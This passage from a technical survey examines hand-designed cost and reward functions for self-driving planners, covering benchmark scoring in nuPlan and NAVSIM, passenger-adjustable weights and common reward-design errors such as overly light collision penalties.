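The weights of Huang and colleagues have a related problem, because their reward includes speed but has no term for the speed limit. The recorded cars took roughly 50 to 70 seconds to cover 640 metres, an average of 33 to 46 km/h, so they had little opportunity to speed. On an empty road, a planner with a positive weight on speed would increase its reward by going faster in each cycle, and the only penalty would be for the discomfort of accelerating.

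Engineers can remove recordings of speeding, fix the relevant weight by hand or make the limit a hard constraint. Aurora, for example, combines a learned cost with hand-written invariants.

### Asking people to compare

People don't always drive the way they think a car should drive. Preference learning therefore shows them two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. A common model applies the formula above to just two candidates:

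P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(J_A − J_B))

With costs of 3.4 for crossing the line and 4.3 for waiting, the algorithm predicts that 71 per cent of people would prefer to cross. If 90 per cent prefer to wait, it has to change the weights until the cost of waiting is 2.2 lower than the cost of crossing. Engineers can also ask people to compare situations that nobody should demonstrate, such as striking a parked car a glancing blow and braking too late for a cyclist.

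The weights then fail to reflect whatever the judges can't perceive. A person watching a video doesn't feel the braking, and can't see the difference between a collision probability of 0.0001 and one of 0.002, because nearly every clip of either manoeuvre ends safely. Comparisons therefore work better for comfort and courtesy than for rare crashes, unless the engineers also show the risk as a number, and even then the judges may find small probabilities hard to compare.

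### Changing the weights during a ride

The weights from all these methods normally stay fixed while the car drives. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let a passenger change them with a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the request along with a description of the scene, the current weights, an explanation of each term and a few rules of thumb. It first writes the intended behaviour, then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for each of six terms: speed tracking, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, sideways deviation and the soft part of the collision risk, but not its fixed penalty. The model can also change the reference speed.

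The software divides each number by the average of the six and multiplies it by a nominal weight that an expert tuned by hand. This keeps the overall size of the weights steady, which MPPI needs. Raising one number therefore lowers the other five weights slightly.

Before the planner uses the new weights, the passenger reads a short description of the change in everyday language, without numbers, and can accept it or ask for something else. After one request to hurry, the passenger read that the car would "still keep an eye on safety". The weights were 8 for speed tracking and 5 for collision risk, and the reference speed was 20 m/s, twice that of a normal ride. The passenger can catch a misunderstood request at this step but cannot check whether the weights fit the description. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge doubts about how faithfully language models explain their own output,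 and rely on the passenger to correct the car's behaviour during the ride.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested eight requests in a simulated merge. The weights mostly changed in the expected direction, but the driving changed little because the surrounding traffic limited the car's speed. Every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds. They report that requests for comfort reduced acceleration and steering rate, but their figures don't consistently support this. After "I'm feeling dizzy", average acceleration was 0.25 m/s², compared with 0.22 m/s² after "you can drive normally", and the steering rate was also higher. "Be conservative" produced the same average acceleration as "We are very late, please be quick".

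A second test used descriptions of the scene instead of passengers' requests. The car had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass, then merge and speed up. With weights for a cautious approach, it yielded safely but was slow to regain speed. With weights for a car that had already merged and had a clear road, it collided with the other vehicle. Switching from the first set to the second after the merge worked.

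The settings that led to the collision were not extreme, since they differ from those for "you can drive normally" in only one number, a 3 instead of a 5 for acceleration. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues did not run the normal settings in this scene, so those might have failed as well. The fixed penalty did not prevent the collision either, even though the language model could not change it. In a real car, a person or a classifier would have to recognise the right moment to switch settings, and switching too early could cause the same crash.

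### What a passenger should be able to change

Tesla has let customers choose between driving profiles such as Chill, Standard and Hurry, which affect how fast the car drives and how readily it changes lanes. Because Tesla uses an end-to-end network, a profile does not necessarily correspond to a set of explicit weights in a cost function.

Passengers have a good claim to decide whether the car takes the motorway and how hard it brakes and corners, since they feel the result. They have a much weaker claim to decide how closely it passes a cyclist, who has not agreed to take a risk so that the passengers can arrive sooner. Requests for more caution need fewer restrictions than requests for less, though a slower car can also cause harm, for example by holding up an ambulance.

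A designer can easily let riders influence terms they shouldn't. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that rider feedback could shape their secondary terms, which include stopping at stop signs. Feedback from impatient riders could then train the car to roll through stop signs.

Locking the safety weights isn't enough either, because the planner's choice depends only on the ratios between weights. In the double-parked van example, the car waits at a cost of 9.1. If a passenger in a hurry raises the weight on lost progress from 0.2 to 0.3, waiting costs 13.1 and crossing the solid line costs 11.5. The car then crosses, with twenty times the collision probability of waiting, even though the weights on collision and on the line haven't changed. To prevent this, the planner should first remove candidates that break the law or exceed a fixed limit on risk, and apply the passenger's preferences only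 to the rest.

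## How planners with hand-designed costs perform in tests

Researchers mostly test planners in simulation, where software scores each drive. Engineers choose the score's terms and weights, so the score is a hand-designed cost function with the sign reversed. A planner can therefore score well because it drives well or because its own cost function resembles the score.

### How the tests score a drive

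The nuPlan simulator takes its roads and traffic from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its closed-loop test, the planner controls the ego vehicle for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or follow a simple formula for keeping their distance (reactive traffic). As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), each scenario's score, out of 100, is based on a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort. The simulator multiplies this average by penalty factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and making too little progress. Most of these penalties reduce the score to zero. Two common test sets are Val14, with 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, and the more difficult Test14-hard.

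NAVSIM uses the same recordings to test planners that work from camera or lidar data. The planner produces a single four-second trajectory, and the software plays it out against the recorded traffic without consulting the planner again. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore regards it as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives this formula for the score in one scene:

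score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold and 1 otherwise. C is 0 if the ride is too rough and 1 otherwise.

The first two factors work much like hard constraints, and the rest is an ordinary weighted sum. A car that covers the full distance but has a near miss scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. The weights give the same score to a car that endangers nobody but stands still when it could have driven on. They may matter less for the ranking of planners, since the top three in NAVSIM's 2024 competition would have been the same with equal weights.

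Averaging over scenes also weakens the hard constraints. A planner that crashes in one scene out of a hundred loses at most one point, which it can recover by making about 2.4 percentage points more progress in the others. (The formula holds only for single scenes, so, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns, it can't reproduce the overall score from averaged terms.)

Progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could cover safely. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8 overall, and lost almost all of the missing points because they covered only 87.5 per cent of that distance. Their collision score was perfect, partly because the test leaves out scenes in which the human scored below 80. DriveSuprim, one of the learned planners that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, scored 93.5 overall.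 It made more progress than the humans, so it came within 1.3 points of them even though its collision score of 98.6 means that it caused a collision in 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of scenes.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes NAVSIM's second version, which adds factors for driving direction and traffic lights, plus a lane-keeping term and a second comfort term, each with a weight of 2. A stationary car can satisfy all of these, so its score rises from 58 to 69. The new version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, but it also excuses copying a human's mistake.

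The test now has two stages. In the second, which follows the first four seconds, the planner drives from several nearby starting points, for which Cao and colleagues generated camera images in advance. The starting points closest to where the first plan ended count most, so the test measures whether a planner that drifts off course can recover.

### PDM-Closed

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues developed for nuPlan, builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

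acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the safety margin. Engineers set the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ by hand. The car accelerates until it is close to its target speed or the gap has shrunk almost to the safety margin.

PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit. It tries each speed along the lane centre and one metre to either side, which gives fifteen candidates. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming other road users keep a constant speed and direction, and picks the highest-scoring one. If that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

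On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic and 93 in non-reactive traffic. IDM alone scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned add-on won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The add-on changed only the later part of each plan, which raised the open-loop score but did not change how the car drove.

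The result is hard to interpret because PDM-Closed picks the best of fifteen candidate trajectories using a function that, in Dauner and colleagues' words, "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics". It also simulates the candidates with the same controller and vehicle model as the test. The result shows that a simple search can find trajectories that score well, but not that the score measures good driving.

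However, the copied score can't explain the whole result, because IDM has no scoring step and still beat every learned planner in that comparison. The lattice planner that Look tested uses its own cost terms and came within 2.8 points of PDM-Closed on Val14 in non-reactive traffic. But Look had tuned the planner's weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios, so the planner wasn't independent of the test either.

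Dauner and colleagues also found that planners with higher open-loop scores can have lower closed-loop scores. A small network that received only the lane centre and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users, scored 86 in the open-loop test, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. In closed-loop driving, the network scored only 50 to 54, because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. Reducing IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48, but lowered its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

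In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on a set of rare scenarios, which was still the highest score of any planner tested. It passed a parked car in only the easiest of ten scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic. None of its candidate paths moves more than a metre from the lane centre, so they would not have included the wider path round the delivery van, 1.5 metres to the left. PDM-Closed also did worse than plain IDM with jaywalkers, and in one scenario it avoided pedestrians by swerving round them at high speed.

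### Sixteen textbook planners

Look's study tests whether older methods can compete without copying the benchmarks' scoring. It combines four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing a trajectory and runs the resulting sixteen planners on three benchmarks.

In the open-loop test on nuScenes, a lattice planner on the reference path came closer to the human trajectory than the planner of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023, with an average error of 0.735 metres against 0.947. Its collision rate was lower than that of UniAD's planner when checked with the true outline of the car (0.14 per cent against 0.53), but higher with a coarser outline (0.75 per cent against 0.28). Look traces most of the collisions in the coarser check to two scenes in which the ego vehicle stands still and the check misplaces it. The error figures are weak evidence of good driving, because a network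 that mainly extrapolates the car's own motion does even better on a related measure.

On nuPlan's Test14-hard with reactive traffic, the lattice planner scored 79.3. Look's results table lists 75.2 for PDM-Closed, a figure from earlier published work, while its abstract lists 76.1. The lattice planner is ahead by either figure, but the comparison favours it because Test14-hard was built from scenarios that PDM-Closed handles poorly. On Val14 with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed led by 92.1 to 90.4.

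The third benchmark, HUGSIM, is more demanding because the planner has to rely on imperfect perception. No planner received a detailed map or the true positions of other cars. The simulator renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and can add other cars. Its score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its planner.

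Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower, but the difference exceeded two standard errors for only six of the nine and two of the seven. The best planner, which scored 41.8, searches for a path the car can follow given its turning circle, then refines the trajectory by numerical optimisation. A similar planner with a randomised path search scored 41.0, so the best result probably wasn't due to chance from trying sixteen combinations.

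The gain of the best planner depended on what the added cars were doing:

| Added cars | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Steering at the ego vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |
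| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |

The textbook planner's path search goes round standing cars, and the planner hit them in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. With oncoming cars, the textbook planner compares its position with the other car's predicted position at every time step. This doesn't help when the other car steers at the ego vehicle, because UniAD's predictions don't include the turn. The textbook planner also drove more slowly, so it was sometimes hit where UniAD's planner had already driven past.

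The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's planner, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. It gained 4.0 points in the scenarios where it was much slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in those where the two drove at nearly the same speed.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception network, so Look concludes that UniAD's planner, not the perception, caused those crashes. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a car on a different path records different images, which may be easier to interpret. In another 131 of the 182 runs, the textbook planner also hit a car. Look did not repeat the test with the true positions of the other cars, so the cause of those crashes remains unknown.

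HUGSIM's score also helps the textbook planner because it doesn't take driving direction into account. A planner can use the oncoming lane without penalty, which makes it easier to pass standing cars. nuPlan penalises driving in the oncoming lane. The planner that did best on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 in non-reactive traffic, 11.2 points below PDM-Closed.

### Learned planners and rule-based selection

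UniAD is no longer among the best learned systems. On the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, the newer learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9, ahead of all sixteen textbook planners. DrivoR, another learned model, scored 35.3. On NAVSIM, DrivoR scores higher than hand-designed planning, the reverse of their order on HUGSIM. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports up to 94.6 for DrivoR when trained with additional simulated data, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed, although PDM-Closed receives the true positions of everything around it.

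Some planners combine a learned model with hand-designed rules. PLUTO generates several trajectories with a neural network and can then use PDM-Closed's scoring function to help choose one. Diffusion Planner generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one, and a rule-based step can refine the result.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use reinforcement learning instead, so their planner learns by trial and error in simulation. They found fault with an older, more complicated reward that added up terms for speed, position and heading. Cars trained with it sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned a steady reward for driving at the "correct" speed of zero. Their simpler reward for each time step is:

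r = RC × Π p − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car breaks a soft constraint, such as the speed limit, which lowers it. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and adds a penalty T of 1. The main deterrent is therefore losing the points for the rest of the route. A crash at the start loses about 100 points, but a crash with 1% of the route left loses only about 2.

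The simple reward needed much more data. With small batches of experience per update, it produced a worse driver than the old reward, scoring 21 against 34 in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. With batches four times as large, it scored 38, while the old reward fell to 2. After far more training, CaRL scored 64, still behind the 73 of PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. But PDM-Lite has an unfair advantage because it receives the type of each upcoming hazard from the simulator.

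Look's comparison of nuPlan scores includes these planners:

| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice on mapped route | hand-designed | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-designed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
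| Diffusion Planner, refined | combined | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| PLUTO | combined | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |

A combined planner has the highest score in every column. Refinement raises Diffusion Planner's score by 10.1 points on Val14 in reactive traffic and by 12.8 on Test14-hard. Hand-written rules evidently still help a learned planner in nuPlan, though some of the benefit may again arise because the rules resemble the scoring criteria.

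Learned planners can have the same circularity problem. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately designed CaRL's reward so that the best possible policy would also get the best test score. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score both to construct its training reward and to evaluate the finished planner. Engineers still had to write CaRL's reward, so its good results don't show that they can do without a hand-designed objective.

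A hand-designed method can also generate the trajectory after a network has chosen the manoeuvre. In *PlanRL* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues train a network to choose an acceleration and a sideways offset, which a Frenet planner turns into a smooth curve. On two CARLA benchmarks, they report driving scores 5 and 11 per cent higher than those of the best learned drivers that output steering and throttle directly. The learned policy replaces the cost function, since there are no candidate trajectories to rank.

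A planner can become safer and still get a lower overall score, so a developer who selects planners by overall score may reject the safer one. When Ye and colleagues added rule costs to the training of Diffusion Planner, its collision score on Val14 in reactive traffic rose from 93.0 to 94.0, but its progress score fell from 96.6 to 94.9 and its overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4.

### What the scores leave out

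nuPlan gives planners perfect perception and an accurate map. Its non-reactive vehicles keep to their recorded movements even if the ego vehicle is in the way, which makes them unrealistically aggressive. The reactive ones follow their lane centres and are unrealistically passive. If a planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it, because the original sensors had not yet recorded them at that point. HUGSIM tests perception as well, but adds only cars, so it reveals little about how a planner treats pedestrians or cyclists who behave unexpectedly.

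The scores also leave out things that matter for safety. Neither nuPlan's closed-loop score nor the first version of NAVSIM checks whether the ego vehicle obeys traffic lights and stop signs. Neither treats the ego vehicle as at fault in a typical collision where another vehicle hits it from behind, so braking sharply in front of a lorry may not be penalised. NAVSIM gives a score of zero for hitting a pedestrian, whether at 10 km/h or 60 km/h.

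CARLA's scoring distinguishes between types of collision, but its weights are debatable. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, avoids this by reporting slow driving separately.

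Several studies have examined whether simpler tests predict the results of more elaborate ones. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a straight-line fit to their two-stage score explained 80 per cent of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, while a single-stage test explained 70 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that NAVSIM and Bench2Drive ranked eight learned planners similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order.

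NAVSIM's progress term alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, while its collision term had a correlation of only 0.45. The lower figure does not show that avoiding collisions matters little, because all eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 and one planner strongly affects the result. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth on Bench2Drive, and without it the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor ranking partly to penalties for slow driving, but the scores they compare come from the version of the test that reports slow driving separately.

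These studies compare simulation results with each other, not with crashes on public roads. Val14 is too small to measure rare crashes, since its 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds add up to 4.7 hours of driving. In non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's collision score of 98.1 means it had an at-fault collision in at least 21 scenarios. A replay of the human drivers scores only 98.8, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifts from the recorded path. A planner with no collisions in those 4.7 hours could still have a true crash rate as high as one every hour and a half in traffic of that kind, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

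## Errors in the design of cost functions

A few hours of simulated testing can't measure rare crashes, but engineers can find some errors in a cost function without any driving. They take two drives that everyone would rank the same way, add up the cost of each, and check that the better drive has the lower total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks based on ideas like this one. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and analysed ten in detail. The reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, so the results don't describe current cars. The checks work for any reward function, and equally for a planner's cost function.

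### A crash halfway or a parked car

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply.)

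When a reward function penalizes collisions too lightly, it is usually because the reward for driving builds up at every time step, while the collision penalty applies once. In a reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used for a roundabout in 2019, a collision deducts 10 points, which a car doing 5 m/s regains in about 0.2 seconds because it gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second. The original reward for the CARLA simulator gives one point per metre. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the greatest possible damage, as much as the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

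A crash also ends the run in both cases, so a car that is already driving scores more if it avoids crashing and earns the reward for the rest of the route. But a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores more by setting off than by staying parked.

A much newer reward, by Jaeger and colleagues, fails the same check. Its collision penalty is 1, so a car that crashes halfway along its route earns 49 points, while a car that stays parked earns none. They keep the penalty small on purpose, because the car crashes often early in training and with a large penalty it would learn not to set off.

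The table adds the two older rewards that passed. One is from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving among pedestrians, and the other is by Isele and colleagues, for junctions with a blocked view. The table also includes the first version of the NAVSIM score, for a single scene.

| Reward or score | Crash | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
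| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| NAVSIM, one scene | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and their final result agrees with that figure.)

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. The indifference check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the two are equal when:

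G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, arrival is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. Driving then breaks even when the probability of arrival, p, is 10/11, or ten arrivals for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, that is one crash per 105 km. Any car that crashes less often has a higher expected total if it drives than if it stays parked. To set the break-even point at one crash per 500,000 km, engineers need almost 50,000 arrivals per crash and therefore a penalty of about 500,000.

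LeTS-Drive's reward breaks even at 25 arrivals per crash on 40-metre routes, or about one crash per kilometre. The reward of Isele and colleagues breaks even at one crash per 110 metres. LeTS-Drive's break-even crash rate is 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 or 17. The other seven rewards favour driving at any crash rate, so all nine favour driving even when the car crashes more often than a drunk teenager. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but those assumptions would have to be very wrong to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

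Whether a parked car scores better than a moving one depends on how "parked" is defined. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car scores −120 because it receives a small penalty at each step until the run ends after two minutes. If a car that is never switched on scored zero, it would beat even a perfect drive, which scores −31.

The NAVSIM score passes the preference check, but its break-even crash rate is alarmingly high. Driving scores higher on average than standing still as long as the car crashes in fewer than five of every twelve four-second scenes. This matters more because researchers use the score to train planners as well as to compare them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists it among the training rewards.

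The main argument for low collision penalties, and the reason for Jaeger and colleagues' choice, is that an untrained system facing a realistic penalty learns never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. The argument doesn't apply to a planner with a hand-designed cost, because it doesn't learn by crashing.

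### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, steering straight or not changing lanes. One penalised having the turn signal on. Such rewards cause problems when good driving requires breaking the habit. Knox and colleagues cite the standard textbook advice against them, which is to specify what the machine should achieve rather than how it should behave.

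A penalty for leaving the lane centre can outweigh a reduction in collision risk. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is about to pass a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide. If the car keeps to the lane centre, the gap is 0.5 metres. Moving 0.8 metres to the left widens the gap to 1.3 metres and keeps the car inside its lane. With invented figures, the move lowers the collision probability from 0.003 to 0.0005, which reduces the collision cost by 2.5 at a weight of 1,000. But a centring cost of 5e², where e is the offset in metres, adds 3.2, so the car stays 0.5 metres from the cyclist even though the space on its left is usable. The best remedy is to penalise crossing the lane boundary and keep only a very weak pull towards the centre, as Ye and colleagues do.

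Test scores contain the same error. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the lane-keeping term in NAVSIM's second version, which a car fails if it is more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds. A car steering around the cyclist could easily fail. The recorded human drivers met the lane-keeping requirement in only 87 per cent of test scenes. The researchers then collected 663 pairs of trajectories, one human and one artificial, in which lane keeping conflicted with progress. An expert preferred the human trajectory in 608 pairs, whether the human or the artificial one had left the centre. The expert was one of the researchers, and the team dropped pairs that were too hard to judge, so real cases are probably less clear-cut.

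NAVSIM does not penalize a planner for violations that the human driver also committed. This exemption helps in a test, but a car on the road cannot apply it because it has no recording of a human driving in the same scene.

Habits can make training faster, and there is a safe way to use them. The engineers choose a quantity Φ, such as closeness to the destination, and reward only its change from one step to the next:

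extra reward = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the extra reward is the change in a value, it adds up over a whole drive to the final value minus the initial one, so a car that drives in circles gains nothing. If every run starts and ends with the same values, the extra reward can't change which drive ranks highest. None of the eight publications that Knox and colleagues analysed in detail and found to reward habits discussed such a guarantee.

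Designers still commonly reward driving habits. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 review of work in the CARLA simulator, lists reward terms for heading, steering and braking. It also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car receives throughout the run.

### Missing terms

A planner does not optimize for anything its cost function leaves out. If the function rewards progress but has no term for the passengers' experience, for example, the planner may accelerate and brake harshly. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a complete measure of driving might include: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside.

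Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested the first NAVSIM score, which gives no weight to driving direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in almost everything the score measures, but one trajectory in each pair went against the traffic. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, and the mean difference in score was 0.00002.

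They also compared driving models before and after training on such scores. Training raised the score of one model, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. Another model, NoRD, improved on all three. Driving can therefore get worse when a score leaves out a term, but it does not always do so.

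A cost function can also include a term that is too coarse to have much effect. The planners failed NAVSIM's pass-or-fail comfort term in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations. The simulator also measures comfort after a controller has smoothed the plan. The newer, trained version of the DiffusionDrive model plans paths whose heading wobbles about three times as much as the older version's, but when Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70 per cent of the wobble, the average score changed by less than 0.01.

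Designers can correct an omission by adding the missing term. *RAPiD* (2026), for example, trains its planner with a version of PDM-Closed's scoring function that has extra penalties for following too closely and for speeding. New terms can also reveal that an earlier improvement came partly at the expense of something the old function did not measure. In NAVSIM's second version, which has extra terms, ReCogDrive-2B scored 0.278 before training and 0.270 after it, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. After training, it stayed on the road more often, but in the first stage its score for comfort across successive plans fell from 0.76 to 0.33.

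No list of cost terms is complete. Listing the desired outcomes before writing any formulas helps because someone else can then compare the formulas with those outcomes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts this way, with a guided procedure for identifying the outcomes that matter from a description of the task.

### Counting the same outcome twice

Two terms in a cost function can measure the same thing under different names. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include damage to the ego vehicle, so the function counts this damage twice but injuries to other people once.

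Double counting can also make a car less careful. In the earlier pedestrian example, staying at 50 km/h had a cost of 8.3, all of it from risk, and slowing to 30 km/h had a cost of 6.0, including 4 for lost time and comfort. Suppose another engineer adds a term for deviation from the desired speed, which adds another 4 to the cost of slowing down. Each term looks reasonable on its own, but together they raise the cost of slowing to 10.0, so the car passes the pedestrian at 50 km/h even though the weight on risk hasn't changed.

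Designers can avoid double counting by splitting overlapping terms until each outcome appears only once. They could split the collision penalty into terms for harm to people, damage to other property and repairs to the ego vehicle. The old repair term would then cover only wear. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* automates part of this by searching for the lowest-cost set of terms that covers enough of the listed outcomes.

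Double counting is hard to eliminate from a planner's cost function because some overlap between terms is deliberate. A penalty for driving close to a cyclist partly repeats the collision probability, but it also protects the cyclist if the prediction is wrong and makes the pass less frightening. Engineers who keep both terms should at least set their weights together.

### Tuning by trial and error

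Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched the car drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. The final reward may therefore suit only the scenes, training time and learning algorithm they used.

Automated optimisation can overfit in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues tested trained models in 288 difficult scenes under two conditions. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. Without it, the number rose from 26 to 111. The scores of two sizes of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and worsened without it, while two other planners improved under both conditions. Zhu and colleagues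 suggest that the controller may have filtered out flaws in the plans, but they haven't isolated the cause.

Engineers may adjust the reward, according to Knox and colleagues, if watching the car changes their view of what good driving is, or if they adjust only an extra reward that they have kept separate from the true one. To look for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with some bad behaviour, editing out only that behaviour and comparing the total rewards of the two versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward is at fault and more training won't help.

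Tuning a cost function is safer with a fixed outside standard. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's, but warns that this is unreliable if people's answers don't reflect what they believe. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the cost function in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, a figure meant for small changes in the risk of death. If engineers price delay at 20 dollars an hour (an invented figure), saving an hour justifies an extra risk of death of at most 1 in 580,000. People can dispute either price, whereas they have no basis for disputing a weight of 300 that someone found by experiment.

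There is a good argument that a planner should sometimes minimise a cost that differs from the true one. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated a car behind a slower one. The planner looked five steps ahead in a fifteen-step task. Changing lanes was best over the whole task, but within five steps the car would be penalised for crossing the lane line and gain little speed, so it stayed behind. The researchers used software to try 85 cost functions and judged each by the true cost of the resulting drive. The best one penalised staying in the centre of the lane, which made the car overtake and reduced the true cost by 86 per cent.

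This "wrong" habit term improves driving, so the rule against habit terms can't be absolute for a planner with a short horizon. Designers still have to define the true cost separately so they can tell whether the planner drives better with the other cost. The software tuned and tested the cost from the same starting position in this experiment, so the 86 per cent result is weak evidence of how the planner would perform on other roads.

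### The car that never moves

If every option carries some risk, a planner that weights risk too heavily may choose to stand still. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a car has to take some residual risk of collision to drive at all.

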